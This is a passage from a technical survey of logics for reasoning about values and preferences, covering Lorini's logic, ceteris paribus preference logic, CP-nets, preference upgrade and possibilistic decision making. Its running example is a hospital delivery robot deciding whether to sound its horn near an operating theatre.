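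A weakness of the definition is that it treats everything the agent is unsure about as open to choice. Suppose the blocked robot does not know whether it is near the theatre. A world where it sounds the horn far from the theatre satisfies safety and punctuality, and no other world it considers possible is better. The robot can therefore "rationally choose" to sound the horn and be far from the theatre, even though it cannot choose its location. A designer should settle such facts before applying C, or keep the robot's actions separate from its uncertainty. Lorini plans to compare C with "seeing to it that" (STIT) logic, which takes an agent's choices as given instead of computing them from values.

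### Why the robot needs priorities

LEV has the same weakness as inclusion comparison. It cannot rank asking against using the horn, even near the theatre, so both are best alternatives there and the robot can rationally choose the dangerous one.

Lorini suggests counting satisfied values as a variant for future work. Near the theatre, this favours asking by two values to one, while far from it the count is tied at two each. Counting makes every pair of worlds comparable, but it assumes that all values have the same weight. The result also depends on how finely the designer divides the values. If the hospital replaced courtesy with two values, not annoying visitors and not waking patients, asking would win far from the theatre too, even on an urgent delivery.

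Even near the theatre, the count depends on which worlds the model includes, because LEV stores values as sets of worlds. In the model with only two worlds, safety and courtesy are both true only in the asking world, so they are the same set and count once, which makes the score one to one. Adding a third world, in which the robot asks politely but someone is still annoyed, separates the two values and restores the score of two to one. Inclusion avoids this problem because merging two values that are always satisfied together does not change the ordering.

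A designer can build priorities into the formulas by hand, because an agent that values a conjunction need not value its parts. The two lists below reproduce all four results of the lexicographic ranking.

| Delivery | Formulas valued | Far from theatre | Near theatre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | safe; safe ∧ courteous; safe ∧ courteous ∧ punctual | ask | ask |
| Urgent | safe; safe ∧ punctual; safe ∧ punctual ∧ courteous | horn | ask |

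On an urgent delivery near the theatre, for example, asking satisfies "safe" and sounding the horn satisfies nothing on the list. But punctuality now counts on a routine delivery only if the robot is also courteous, so two safe but rude options rank equally even if one is an hour late. Ranking all eight combinations of the three values takes seven such formulas. The hospital would also have to replace the list whenever a delivery became urgent, even though its three values stayed the same.

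Lorini's earlier logic of moral agents, published in 2015, did have degrees. Lorini (2017), in *A Formal Theory of Moral Agents*, summarises it. Desires and moral values each have a strength, and a number m, the agent's moral sensitivity, sets how far each kind affects its preferences. At 0 the agent follows its desires alone, and at the maximum it follows its moral values alone. In between, an agent that desires φ to degree k and ψ to degree g is certain to prefer φ if, for every degree h on the scale,

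(max − m) × k > m × h + (max − m) × g

The term with h allows for any moral value of ψ, up to the highest on the scale. Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 10, and the robot desires the horn to degree 8 and asking to degree 1. With a moral sensitivity of 2, the left side is 64 and the right side is at most 28, so the robot prefers the horn to asking, even beside an operating theatre. With a sensitivity of 5, the sides are 40 and 55, so moral values can change which it prefers. A designer who wanted desires never to outweigh safety would have to work out in advance which sensitivities are high enough.

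The separation of desires from moral values goes back to Lorini's 2012 paper *On the logical foundations of moral agency*, which used a variant of STIT logic. Lorini attributes this view to the economist John Harsanyi and contrasts it with Amartya Sen's view that a moral value ranks whole preference orderings. LEV leaves out desires and also graded values, which Lorini lists as a longer-term aim. Handling the blocked robot requires at least a ranking of values. *Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values* (Grandi, Lorini and Parker, 2023) uses such a ranking, comparing plans by a value base with priority levels.

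### Adopting a new value

Suppose the robot starts with only safety and courtesy as values. Far from the theatre, asking satisfies both values and sounding the horn satisfies only safety, so the robot strictly prefers asking. The hospital then tells it to value punctuality as well. Lorini models this change with an operation called value expansion, where [+ψ]φ means that φ is true after the agent adopts the value ψ.

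Expansion adds ψ to the agent's list of values, stops counting worlds where ψ is false as ideal, and deletes every comparison w ≼ v in which ψ is true at w and false at v. The robot arrives on time in the horn world but not in the asking world, so expansion deletes the comparison that ranked the asking world at least as good as the horn world, leaving the two incomparable. Expansion is a special case of preference upgrade, a general operation for changing a preference ordering.

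Because expansion only deletes comparisons, a new value can break a tie, by deleting one of the two comparisons that made a pair of worlds equally good, or turn a strict preference into incomparability. It can never reverse a strict preference, and incomparable worlds stay incomparable however many values the agent adopts. A hospital therefore cannot resolve the robot's conflict by giving it more values. It has to rank the values, replace them or remove one. Lorini leaves two operations of this kind to future work: value forgetting, which removes a value, and value revision, which adds one and then restores consistency.

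Expansion can also violate the earlier restrictions. To preserve realism, the agent should adopt ψ only if it considers ψ possible. To preserve consistency, ψ must be true in at least one of the agent's ideal worlds. Punctuality fails this test because the robot's only ideal world is the one where it asks. Lorini's version also lets a whole group adopt a value at once, but it assumes that everyone knows of the change, so modelling a robot that receives a private instruction would require an extension of the logic.

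Adding [+ψ] does not let the language express anything new. A set of equivalences called reduction axioms translates each formula with the operator into one without it. Atomic facts do not change, so [+ψ]p becomes p. A world is ideal after the change if it was ideal before and satisfies ψ, so [+ψ]id becomes id ∧ ψ. For preferences, the translation depends on whether ψ is true at the current world:

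[+ψ][≼]φ ↔ (ψ → [≼](ψ → [+ψ]φ)) ∧ (¬ψ → [≼][+ψ]φ)

After the robot adopts a value ψ, the worlds at least as good as a given world remain so, except that if ψ is true in the given world, any where ψ is false are dropped. For example, suppose the robot adopts punctuality. It is punctual in the world where it uses its horn, so a world where it asks is still at least as good only if it was before and the robot is punctual there too. No world meets these conditions, because asking makes the robot late.

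Repeating these steps eventually removes every [+ψ], so a proof system for the original language also covers the extended one. However, the axiom above copies [+ψ]φ twice, so translating a formula with many nested preference operators can make it grow exponentially.

### Axioms and what they can prove

The axioms for K are the standard ones for knowledge in the modal system S5: what the agent knows is true, and it knows what it does and does not know. The axioms for [≼] are those of S4, which correspond to a reflexive and transitive ordering. Seven more connect the operators:

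- Kφ → [≼]φ: better worlds never go beyond what the agent considers possible.
- Vφ → KVφ: the agent knows its values.
- K(φ ↔ ψ) → (Vφ → Vψ): known equivalents have the same value.
- (Vφ ∧ φ) → [≼]φ: a value satisfied here is satisfied at every world at least as good.
- (Vφ ∧ id) → φ: an ideal world satisfies every value.
- [≼]φ → K(id → φ): ideal worlds are at least as good as any other.
- id → [≼]id: any world at least as good as an ideal one is ideal too.

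Realism adds the axiom Kφ → ¬V¬φ, and consistency adds the axiom K̂id. Lorini proves that the system is sound and complete with or without these axioms, meaning that its theorems are exactly the formulas true in every model of the relevant kind.

The robot's conflict follows in two steps. Punctuality is a satisfied value in the horn world, so by the fourth axiom it also holds in every world at least as good. Asking makes the robot late, so no asking world is at least as good as the horn world. By the same argument for courtesy, no horn world is at least as good as the asking world.

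Proving that one option is better is harder. The completeness proof uses quasi-models, weaker structures in which a better world must satisfy every value the worse one satisfies, but satisfying more values does not automatically make a world better. Lorini shows that the language cannot distinguish these structures from the intended models. One can therefore prove from a list of values and facts that one world is not at least as good as another, but never that a less-than-ideal world is at least as good as a different one, because the agent might always have a further value that no formula expresses. For an urgent delivery near the theatre, for example, asking is better in the robot's own model under the compound formulas in the table, but this preference does not follow from those formulas as premises. To establish such a preference, an engineer has to build the model with its complete list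 of values and evaluate the options in it.

### Complexity and automated proof

Lorini argues that the satisfiability problem for LEV is EXPTIME-hard. An agent's preferences relate only worlds in its information set, and K quantifies over that whole set. K therefore works like a universal modality for [≼], that is, an operator that quantifies over every world. Edith Hemaspaandra proved in 1996 that adding a universal modality to a logic with several independent modalities makes satisfiability EXPTIME-hard. This argument does not automatically carry over to the single-agent case, where there is only one preference operator.

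For the upper bound on complexity, Lorini expected filtration, a standard way of shrinking a model to finite size, to show that the problem is decidable. The shrunken model could still be exponentially large, so this method would place the problem only in NEXPTIME, the class of problems an algorithm can solve by guessing an exponentially large solution and then checking it. Lorini conjectured that the complexity is lower and that the problem is EXPTIME-complete.

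*A Proof Calculus for Ethical Reasoning* (Gao, Lorini and colleagues, 2024) proves that the single-agent version is decidable. Its search procedure either finds a proof or returns a finite countermodel, a situation in which the formula is false. For example, an engineer could ask whether valuing courtesy and punctuality rules out choosing the horn. The search would find no proof and return a case like the blocked corridor, which is more useful for debugging than a bare "no". A terminating search does not by itself settle Lorini's conjecture, which also covers several agents.

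The system uses hypersequents. A sequent Γ ⇒ Δ means that if all the formulas in Γ are true, at least one in Δ is true, and a hypersequent is a finite collection of sequents treated as alternatives. Lecture notes from ESSLLI (2024), a European summer school in logic, explain that K needs this extra structure because S5 has no standard sequent calculus without the cut rule. Cut lets a proof use an intermediate lemma, which is awkward for a program because it would have to guess the lemma. According to CORDIS's *Structures for modal and deontic logics*, a report on the European project behind the work, the calculus for LEV uses "hypersequents with blocks" to track how knowledge, preference and value are connected.

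Some preference-based logics require less computation. In *Dyadic Obligations*, Ciabattoni, Olivetti and Parent (2024) studied E, a logic for obligations that depend on a condition, such as what to do after breaking a rule. They proved that checking validity in E is in co-NP, the class of problems whose "no" answers an algorithm can check in polynomial time, and that countermodels have polynomial size. However, E has no separate operator for values, so replacing LEV with it would lose the link from values to preferences.

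### Agents that know every consequence

Unlike any real robot, Lorini's agents are logically omniscient, which means that they know everything that follows from what they know. If a robot knows a floor plan and safety rules that together imply that a corridor is dangerous, then under K it knows this at once, even if working it out would take a week. The problem partly extends to values, because an agent that values φ automatically values anything it knows to be equivalent to φ, however complicated.

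LEV is easier to defend as a specification than as a description of what the robot computes. It specifies which preferences an agent's values and information commit it to, and an engineer can then test whether a faster program produces the same preferences. The corridor has at most 64 worlds, so a program can work out every relevant consequence and the idealisation is harmless. In a larger system the idealisation becomes misleading, because an explanation based on K could imply that the robot knew something it had not had time to derive, which would matter in an inquiry after an accident.

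A separate problem is that whatever an agent knows in LEV is true. A robot with a faulty position sensor may be wrongly confident that the theatre is far away, and K cannot represent that state. More computing power would not help, and the designer would need a belief operator instead.

One way to relax omniscience is to give the agent a belief base, a finite set of formulas it explicitly believes, and to treat their consequences as implicit beliefs. Lorini has developed epistemic logics of this kind, and *A Computationally Grounded Framework for Cognitive Attitudes (extended version)* (2024) draws on them. In the corridor, the robot's base could contain "theatre" and "(horn ∧ theatre) → dangerous" but not "horn → dangerous". The robot would then believe the last formula only implicitly, and a designer could require it to make that inference before using the horn.

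## Stating and using preferences directly in preference logic

People often find it easier to compare two outcomes than to list the values behind the comparison. A ward sister may tell the robot's designer that a courteous delivery is better than a rude one without having decided how courtesy ranks against safety. In preference logic, the designer can state this comparison directly instead of computing it from a set of values. But her statement has several possible meanings, which can lead the robot to different actions.

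### The logic of "better"

Sören Halldén opened the subject in 1957 with *On the Logic of "Better"*, which added two connectives to propositional logic: p > q for "p is better than q" and p ≡ q for "p and q are equally good". In Halldén's main system, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces, "better" is asymmetric and transitive, and it obeys an expansion principle:

p > q ↔ (p ∧ ¬q) > (q ∧ ¬p)

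On this principle, "courtesy is better than punctuality" means that a courteous but late delivery is better than a punctual but rude one. The statement does not cover deliveries with both qualities or neither. It follows that lateness is better than rudeness, because that comparison expands to the same pair. In *Everything Else Being Equal*, van Benthem, Girard and Roy (2009) report Jennings's objection that expansion is a principle of choice, not of preference. The objection matters little here because the blocked robot has to choose anyway.

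Von Wright's *The Logic of Preference* (1963) kept these principles and added a rule for disjunctions and another called amplification. For any r that does not occur in p or q:

p > q ↔ ((p ∧ r) > (q ∧ r)) ∧ ((p ∧ ¬r) > (q ∧ ¬r))

If courtesy is better than rudeness, for example, it is better both on a rainy day and on a dry one. Von Wright used the principles to rewrite each comparison until it compared complete descriptions, then checked whether the result was consistent. *Flexibility in Ceteris Paribus Reasoning* (Seligman and Girard, 2011) quotes his example of preferring a raincoat to an umbrella, everything else being equal. Someone with this preference may still choose an umbrella and boots over a raincoat without boots. Amplification allows for this because it only compares cases where the person has boots with both the raincoat and the umbrella, or with neither.

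Halldén also made "equally good" transitive, which causes problems when small differences add up. If a nurse regards deliveries ten seconds apart as equally good, transitivity implies that a delivery an hour late is as good as a punctual one. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson reviewed weaker principles in 2001. One rules out only cycles of "better". Another, semi-transitivity, requires that if p > q and q > r, then every s is either worse than p or better than r. Semi-transitivity allows the nurse to treat deliveries ten seconds apart as equally good and still prefer a punctual delivery to one an hour late.

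### From comparing worlds to comparing propositions

Halldén and von Wright worked with rules for rewriting formulas. Van Benthem and colleagues start from a preorder on possible worlds and ask what it implies for propositions, which are sets of worlds. Besides ⟨≼⟩, which Lorini's logic also has, they use ⟨≺⟩φ, meaning that φ is true at some strictly better world, and Aφ, meaning that φ is true at every world. They list eight ways to compare propositions, of which two matter most for the ward sister's remark:

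- Every–every: every courteous world is better than every rude one.
- Each–some: each rude world is worse than some courteous one, or A(rude → ⟨≺⟩courteous).

A third meaning is that courtesy is better, all else being equal. The table below shows whether each of the three meanings holds. "All combinations" covers the eight combinations of safety, courtesy and punctuality, ranked in the robot's lexicographic order for either kind of delivery. "Corridor" covers the four worlds that can occur on an urgent delivery, where the robot asks or sounds the horn, near the theatre or far from it.

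| Comparison | Worlds | Every–every | Each–some | All else equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe is better than unsafe | all combinations | true | true | true |
| courteous is better than rude | all combinations | false | true | true |
| courteous is better than rude | corridor | false | false | no pairs to compare, if safety and punctuality stay fixed |
| the horn is better than asking | corridor | false | true | false, if the location stays fixed |

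When all combinations of values are compared, an every–every preference holds only for the top-ranked value. A safe but rude delivery ranks above a courteous but dangerous one, so the every–every preference for courtesy fails. A designer who entered both safety and courtesy in this form would get a contradiction.

Each–some is too weak in a more dangerous way. On an urgent delivery, the best of the four corridor worlds is the one where the robot sounds its horn far from the operating theatre, so every world where it asks has a better world where it sounds the horn. This holds even for the world where the robot asks beside the theatre, although sounding the horn there would not bring about the better world. A program that treated "the horn is better than asking" as an instruction would therefore sound the horn beside the theatre.

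The basic language can also express the every–every claim only if the ordering has no incomparable pairs. Van Benthem and colleagues translate the claim as A(courteous → ¬⟨≼⟩rude), meaning that no rude world is at least as good as a courteous one. Under inclusion comparison, asking and the horn are incomparable, so this formula is true both as written and with "courteous" and "rude" swapped. The robot would have to conclude that each is better than the other. No other formula of the language would help, because van Benthem and colleagues construct two models that satisfy exactly the same formulas, even though the every–every claim is true in one and false in the other.

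### All other things being equal

Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011), in *CP-nets*, introduce preferences that hold ceteris paribus, or "all else being equal", by quoting a story about Hansson. He once remarked at home that a round table was better than a square one, but he meant this only for tables of the same height, wood, finish and price.

Van Benthem and colleagues build this condition into the operators. The designer chooses a set Γ of formulas to hold fixed, and the logic ignores comparisons between worlds that disagree on any of them:

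⟨≺, Γ⟩φ is true at w if and only if φ is true at some world v such that w ≺ v and v agrees with w on every formula in Γ.

With Γ = {theatre}, the claim about the horn becomes A(ask → ⟨≺, Γ⟩horn). This is false because the only horn world beside the theatre is worse than asking there.

The result depends on what goes into Γ. Von Wright would hold fixed everything the comparison does not mention. In the corridor, that leaves no pairs to compare, because asking and sounding the horn differ in both courtesy and punctuality. Boutilier and colleagues make the same point about trade-offs. Someone who prefers a₁ to a₂ and b₁ to b₂, each with all else equal, has not said whether a₁ with b₂ is better than a₂ with b₁. The ward sister's remark therefore cannot settle what the blocked robot should do. A designer who drops punctuality from Γ to get an answer is in effect ranking courtesy above punctuality,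 which the ward sister never did.

"Ceteris paribus" can also mean "all else being normal". An urgent delivery would then count as an exception to the rule about courtesy. Van Benthem and colleagues leave the full version of this reading to logics with beliefs or defaults and develop the equality reading. Liu (2013) notes in *New Logical Perspectives on Ceteris Paribus Preference* that they give a complete axiomatisation for the equality reading when Γ is finite. In game theory, if Γ fixes what every other player does, the logic can express a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only their own action.

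### Conditional preference networks

A conditional preference network (CP-net) stores many ceteris paribus preferences in a compact form. It is a graph whose nodes are variables, each with a table of preferences over its values. Suppose that on an urgent delivery the robot also plans its route and its speed after the corridor clears:

| Variable | Depends on | Preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Route | nothing | away from the theatre > past the theatre |
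| Signal | route | away: horn > ask; past: ask > horn |
| Speed | signal | horn: fast > slow; ask: slow > fast |

The graph has an arrow from route to signal and another from signal to speed, so route is the "parent" of signal and signal is the parent of speed. Each preference holds with all other variables fixed. For example, the robot prefers to go slowly after asking because people are still stepping aside. The saving grows with the number of variables. Twenty two-valued variables with at most two parents each need no more than 80 preferences, while there are over a million outcomes to rank.

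An improving flip changes one variable to a value that its table prefers, given the current values of its parents. One outcome dominates another if a sequence of improving flips leads up to it. Here is a sequence from the worst outcome to the best:

1. past the theatre, horn, slow
2. past the theatre, horn, fast
3. past the theatre, ask, fast
4. past the theatre, ask, slow
5. away from the theatre, ask, slow
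6. away from the theatre, horn, slow
7. away from the theatre, horn, fast

The remaining outcome, asking and then going fast on the route away from the theatre, ranks between outcomes 3 and 5 but is incomparable with outcome 4. Its route is better than outcome 4's, but its signal is worse and its speed does not suit the signal. The two outcomes are incomparable because a CP-net has no rule for weighing two lower failures against a higher one.

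The sequence also reveals a priority that the designer never stated. Outcome 6, where only the speed is wrong, ranks above outcome 5, where only the signal is wrong, because a parent's preference automatically outranks its child's. Gouider (2017), in *Graphical Preference Representation under a Possibilistic Framework*, criticises CP-nets for such "debatable priorities" and for lacking a logical counterpart. The criticism is fair for the robot. Speed depends on signal because of how people move in a corridor, which is no reason to treat the signal as more important. Some extensions at least make priorities explicit. In TCP-nets, one of several related languages handled by the reasoner in *CRISNER* (2015), a designer can state that one variable matters more than another.

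If the graph has no cycles, the program can find the best outcome in time linear in the number of variables by going through them from parents to children and giving each its preferred value. This "forward sweep" also works when some values are already fixed. For example, if the robot has to pass the theatre, the sweep selects asking and going slowly. If the delivery is routine, the designer changes one line so that the robot prefers asking on either route, and the network then matches the lexicographic ranking in all four situations. Boutilier and colleagues describe a system that uses the sweep to lay out medical records. When a doctor opens a scan, the program fixes that choice and recalculates how to display the notes and other images.

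Deciding whether one outcome dominates another can be much harder. For some acyclic networks the problem is in NP, or even in P. But Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues (2014) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* that it is PSPACE-complete in general, even when every variable has only two values. Their proof uses a translation from planning problems. An improving flip resembles an action available only under certain conditions, so finding a sequence of flips resembles finding a plan.

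Preferences can depend on each other in a cycle and still be consistent. A diner may prefer red wine with meat and white wine with fish, but also meat with red wine and fish with white. Goldsmith and colleagues point out that these preferences are consistent but that no acyclic CP-net produces the same ordering. Other cyclic dependencies make the preferences inconsistent. Suppose the robot prefers to go fast after using the horn and slowly after asking, but also prefers to ask when it will go fast and to use the horn when it will go slowly. It could then keep improving its plan forever, cycling through the same four plans. Checking a network for such loops is also PSPACE-complete.

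A robot that only needs the best action can avoid these computational demands by using an acyclic network and the sweep, as long as its circumstances only fix the values of individual variables. Constraints that link variables make the problem hard again. For example, if the hospital bans going fast after the horn, the sweep selects a forbidden plan on the route away from the theatre. According to Goldsmith and colleagues, checking that no other permitted plan dominates a given one is PSPACE-complete.

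### Changing preferences

Suppose a nurse calls the robot during a routine delivery to say that it has become urgent. In 2007, Johan van Benthem and Fenrong Liu published a dynamic logic of preference upgrade, which treats such an instruction as an operation on the ordering of worlds. Souza, Vieira and colleagues (2019), in *A Dynamic Preference Logic for reasoning about Agent Programming*, use three operations of this kind:

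- Radical upgrade by φ puts every world where φ is true above every world where it is false and otherwise leaves the order alone.
- Natural contraction by φ moves the best worlds where φ is false up to the top, so that the agent no longer insists on φ.
- Public announcement of φ deletes the worlds where φ is false.

A radical upgrade can reverse a strict preference, whereas adopting a new value in Lorini's logic only deletes comparisons. But an upgrade can move a value too high. The routine order is safety, courtesy, punctuality. Upgrading by "punctual" puts punctuality above safety as well as courtesy, so the robot would now sound the horn beside the theatre. A further upgrade by "safe" gives safety, punctuality, courtesy, which is the correct order for an urgent delivery. The latest upgrade always has the highest priority, so the designer should make the robot perform both upgrades before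 it acts. Learning that the theatre is near is a public announcement, which changes the robot's best option from sounding the horn to asking but leaves its ranking of the remaining worlds unchanged.

A designer can use these operations without storing the whole ordering. A priority graph is a set of formulas with a strict partial order of importance, and it determines an ordering of worlds lexicographically. Liu proved that every preorder on worlds comes from some priority graph, so preferences stated directly can in principle always be derived from formulas ranked by importance. However, these formulas may be arbitrary descriptions of worlds that happen to give the right order, rather than values that anyone holds.

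Souza and colleagues apply this to agents with beliefs, desires and intentions (BDI), a common design for agent programs. Their agent has one ordering of worlds by plausibility and another by desirability. It believes ψ if ψ is true in all the most plausible worlds, and desires ψ if it is true in all the most desirable ones. It may intend ψ if it desires ψ, considers ψ possible and does not already believe ψ. To fully intend ψ, it must also have adopted a plan and believe both that it can carry out the plan and that doing so will bring about ψ. For example, a robot that has not yet delivered the blood intends "delivered" only if it has adopted a plan such as asking people to move and then driving on.

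The aim is to let a designer specify in logic how an agent changes its mind, then translate that into a rule for the agent program. For example, Souza and colleagues propose that an agent should drop its intention to achieve ¬φ whenever it comes to believe φ. They combine a contraction of the desirability ordering by ¬φ with a radical upgrade of the plausibility ordering by φ, then translate both into changes to priority graphs. But their formulas have no tense, so the rule is risky. A robot that comes to believe "not delivered" would give up on delivering, when it should do so only if delivery has become impossible.

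### Testing a theory of values on property law

*Modelling Value-oriented Legal Reasoning in LOGIKEY* (Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Lomfeld, 2020) uses preference logic to reconstruct court decisions and checks the reasoning by computer. It encodes a theory of values by Lomfeld, a lawyer and legal philosopher. The LogiKEy method builds such systems in layers, starting with a general logic and adding preference logic, a vocabulary of values, and finally the cases. If the reconstruction of a case fails, the team can revise any layer except the general logic.

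That lowest layer is higher-order logic, which can quantify over predicates and functions as well as individuals. A formula of preference logic becomes a predicate of worlds. For example, ⟨≺⟩φ becomes the property of having a better world where φ is true. This translation let the team use Isabelle/HOL, an existing program for writing and checking proofs in higher-order logic, along with two of its tools. Sledgehammer passes a conjecture to automated provers, and Nitpick searches for finite models and counterexamples.

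Lomfeld's theory has four basic values on two axes, with freedom opposite security, and utility opposite equality. Legal principles combine neighbouring values. For instance, stability combines security and utility, while "will" (free individual choice) combines freedom and utility. Each principle applies to either the plaintiff or the defendant, and a legal rule becomes a conditional preference between principles. The team defines a value conflict as all four basic values applying to the same party, but keeps this separate from logical contradiction, so a conflict does not make everything provable.

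The team also had to decide what it means to prefer one principle to another. They required that if B outweighs A, then B together with any further principle also outweighs A. Of the readings they encoded, only the each–some reading met this requirement and their other conditions on combining principles. They defined "B together with C" as the disjunction B ∨ C, so a world with only one of the two principles satisfies it. Under these definitions, adding a principle can never make a combination worse. Lorini's example of the party where Ann and Bob must not meet suggests that this does not hold for values in general.

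The first case is *Pierson v. Post* (1805). Post was hunting a fox with hounds on public land when Pierson killed it and carried it off, and the court found for Pierson. The computer-checked argument runs as follows:

1. The fox was roaming free and was not a pet, so the case concerns taking a wild animal.
2. In such cases, stability for one party outweighs will for the other.
3. Post's pursuit shows an intention to possess the fox, so a ruling for Post would promote will. Pierson's capture gave possession, so a ruling for Pierson would promote stability.
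4. The court must rule for exactly one of them.
5. In every better world, therefore, the court rules for Pierson.

Sledgehammer also found a proof for Post, in about 20 seconds, once the team had changed the premises. In this version the fox does not count as roaming free, because a professional hunter was chasing it, and a new rule for hunting ranks efficiency and will above stability. The dissenting opinion argued similarly, since hunters protect farms from foxes. The prover shows which premises each side needs, but the court still has to decide between them. The encoding also blurs Post's argument by representing each principle as a set of basic values. Efficiency and stability both combine security and utility, so they become the same set.

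In *Conti v. ASPCA*, a parrot named Chester escaped from its owner, the ASPCA, and Conti caught it. The court found for the ASPCA. The rule for domestic animals ranks the owner's reliance and responsibility above the stability of Conti's possession. Sledgehammer again proved the result.

The tools also verified known results about the preference logic, confirmed that opposed principles produce a value conflict only when they apply to the same party, and found models showing that each case's premises were consistent. People supplied everything specific to the law: the values, the rules ranking them, the facts, the links from facts to values, and background knowledge such as that foxes are animals. The team reached its definition of "promotes" by repeatedly adjusting it using these cases. Because the courts had already decided the cases and the rules reflect their decisions, the cases test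 whether the theory can express the reasoning more than whether it can predict a new ruling, although the team describes the results as successful predictions.

The consistency check is weaker than it looks, because Nitpick searches only finite models, and in every finite model of the premises the actual world has no better worlds. By the definition of "promotes", in every world better than the actual one, the court rules for Pierson exactly when a still better world has stability for Pierson, and for Post exactly when a still better world has will for Post. If a finite model contained any better worlds, at least one of them would have no world better than it. In that world the court could rule for neither party, which contradicts the premises. In finite models, then, "in every better world, the court rules for Pierson" is true only because there are no better worlds, and the same holds for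 the statement about Post. A model with an endless series of better worlds avoids this problem.

The team has since compared Lomfeld's values with those in earlier models of trade-secret and constitutional cases. It has also softened its position on numerical weights, which it now considers possible but unnecessary. It still uses the wild-animal cases as its worked examples. It plans to add conditional rules that allow exceptions, since the logic's original conditional rules do not.

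The robot's rules would run into a related problem. Suppose the designer writes "if routine, courteous is better than punctual" and "if urgent, punctual is better than courteous", using the each–some reading. Each preference covers all worlds, so if the model contains both a routine and an urgent delivery, both preferences hold everywhere. Every courteous world then has a better punctual one, which has a better courteous one, and so on, which is impossible in a finite model. Ceteris paribus operators, which the team encoded but did not use in its cases, solve this. With Γ = {urgent, theatre}, two formulas give the same four verdicts as the lexicographic ranking:

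A((urgent ∧ ¬theatre ∧ ask) → ⟨≺, Γ⟩horn)

A(((¬urgent ∨ theatre) ∧ horn) → ⟨≺, Γ⟩ask)

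## Ranking values and deciding under uncertainty in possibilistic logic

So far the robot has known where it was when it decided. In practice it works out its position from a map and sensors, and it may have to choose between asking and using the horn when it is only fairly sure that the theatre is far away. Lorini's logic handles this uncertainty badly because it lets an agent "choose" any fact it is unsure about. Possibilistic logic separates uncertain facts from the actions an agent can choose. The designer gives each of the robot's beliefs a degree of certainty and each of its values a degree of priority, and a single rule combines the two.

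### Possibility and necessity

A possibility distribution π gives each world a degree from 0 (excluded) to 1 (fully plausible). At least one world should have degree 1, since something has to be the case. Two measures extend these degrees from worlds to propositions:

Π(p) = the highest π(w) among the worlds w where p is true

N(p) = 1 − Π(¬p)

Π(p), the possibility of p, measures how well p fits what the agent knows. N(p), the necessity of p, measures how certain the agent is of p, and it depends on the most plausible world where p is false. If the robot gives "far from the theatre" possibility 1 and "near the theatre" possibility 0.5, it is certain to degree 0.5 that it is far away and not at all certain that it is near.

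A robot that has no idea where it is gives both "near" and "far" possibility 1, so neither has any necessity. A single probability distribution cannot represent this state, because the two probabilities must add up to 1, so giving one proposition probability 0 means giving the other probability 1. In *40 Years of Research in Possibilistic Logic* (2025), Dubois and Prade trace possibility theory to the economist G. L. S. Shackle, who graded events by how much they would surprise someone, and to L. A. Zadeh, who developed graded possibility independently while modelling the information that ordinary language conveys.

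The two measures combine by maximum and minimum:

Π(p ∨ q) = max(Π(p), Π(q))

N(p ∧ q) = min(N(p), N(q))

The necessity of a disjunction is at least max(N(p), N(q)), but it can be higher. For example, the robot can be certain that it is on the second or third floor without having any idea which.

### Weighted formulas and the weakest link

A formula of basic possibilistic logic is a pair (p, α), which means that p is certain to at least degree α. A base of such formulas determines a possibility distribution. A world that satisfies every formula has possibility 1, and any other world has possibility 1 − α, where α is the highest degree among the formulas it violates.

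A conclusion is only as strong as its weakest premise, so from (p, α) and (p → q, β) the agent may infer (q, min(α, β)). Dubois and Prade date this idea back to Theophrastus, Aristotle's successor. Lang, Dubois and Prade (2013) explain in *A Logic of Graded Possibility and Certainty Coping with Partial Inconsistency* that if several proofs lead to the same conclusion, the conclusion takes the degree of the strongest proof.

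Suppose the robot's base contains three formulas about its position:

- (detour, 1): its planned route goes around the theatre.
- (detour → ¬theatre, 0.5): on such a route it is far from the theatre, unless it has lost its way.
- (beacon → theatre, 0.7): if it picks up the theatre's radio beacon, it is near.

From the first two, the robot infers (¬theatre, 0.5). Then it picks up the beacon and adds (beacon, 1). It can now prove theatre to degree 0.7 and ¬theatre to degree 0.5, and therefore a contradiction to degree 0.5. The highest degree to which a base entails a contradiction is its inconsistency level. The robot keeps only the conclusions above that level, because the contradiction entails every formula to degree 0.5. It therefore concludes that it is near the theatre and withdraws its earlier conclusion. Dubois, Lang and Prade give an example with the same structure in *Possibilistic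 logic*, in which a sitting president's re-election is certain to degree 0.5 until a scandal makes her defeat certain to degree 0.7.

### Why only the order of the degrees matters

Every step so far compares degrees without adding or multiplying them. If the designer replaced 0.5 and 0.7 with 0.1 and 0.2, the robot would reach the same conclusions. The degrees could even be words, such as "fairly certain", "very certain" and "certain", with 1 − α standing for the operation that reverses the scale. So an engineer only needs to know that the beacon is more reliable than the route plan, not how often it misleads the robot.

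The drawback is that evidence never accumulates. If two independent sensors each indicate "far" to degree 0.5, the robot is still certain only to degree 0.5. A long chain of doubtful steps also counts as no weaker than a single doubtful step. Dubois and Prade mention one remedy for chains, keeping the whole list of degrees used in each proof and comparing the lists.

Because inference uses only the order of the degrees, the weights also add little computation. To check whether a base entails (p, α), a program discards every formula with a degree below α and checks whether the remaining formulas, without their weights, entail p in propositional logic. This takes one call to a satisfiability solver. The set of remaining formulas shrinks as α rises, so the program can use binary search to find the highest α for which the entailment holds. With m different degrees, this takes about log₂ m calls,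 or roughly ten for a thousand degrees. Each call may still be slow, since propositional satisfiability is NP-complete.

### Deciding with two bases

Amgoud and Prade (2012), in *Using arguments for making decisions*, describe a method in which the agent keeps its knowledge in one weighted base and its goals in another. In the goal base, a weight is a priority instead of a degree of certainty. The robot's values can serve as these goals. On an urgent delivery they are:

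(¬dangerous, 1), (¬delayed, 0.6), (¬annoyed, 0.4)

The satisfaction of a world is 1 if it violates none of these, and otherwise 1 minus the highest priority it violates. This is the formula that turned certainties into possibilities, now applied to values. To evaluate an action, the program adds the action to the knowledge base as a certain fact, works out how plausible each world then is and calculates:

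pessimistic utility = the minimum, over all worlds w, of max(1 − π(w), satisfaction(w))

The more plausible a bad world is, the further it can lower the score. A disaster with possibility 0.5 cannot bring the score below 0.5, but one with possibility 1 brings it to 0. The table shows the inner maximum for each case, where "far" always has possibility 1.

| Action and place | Values violated | Satisfaction | Maximum if "near" has possibility 0.5 | Maximum if "near" has possibility 0.7 |
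|---|---|---|---|---|
| ask, far | punctuality | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| ask, near | punctuality | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| horn, far | courtesy | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| horn, near | safety, courtesy | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

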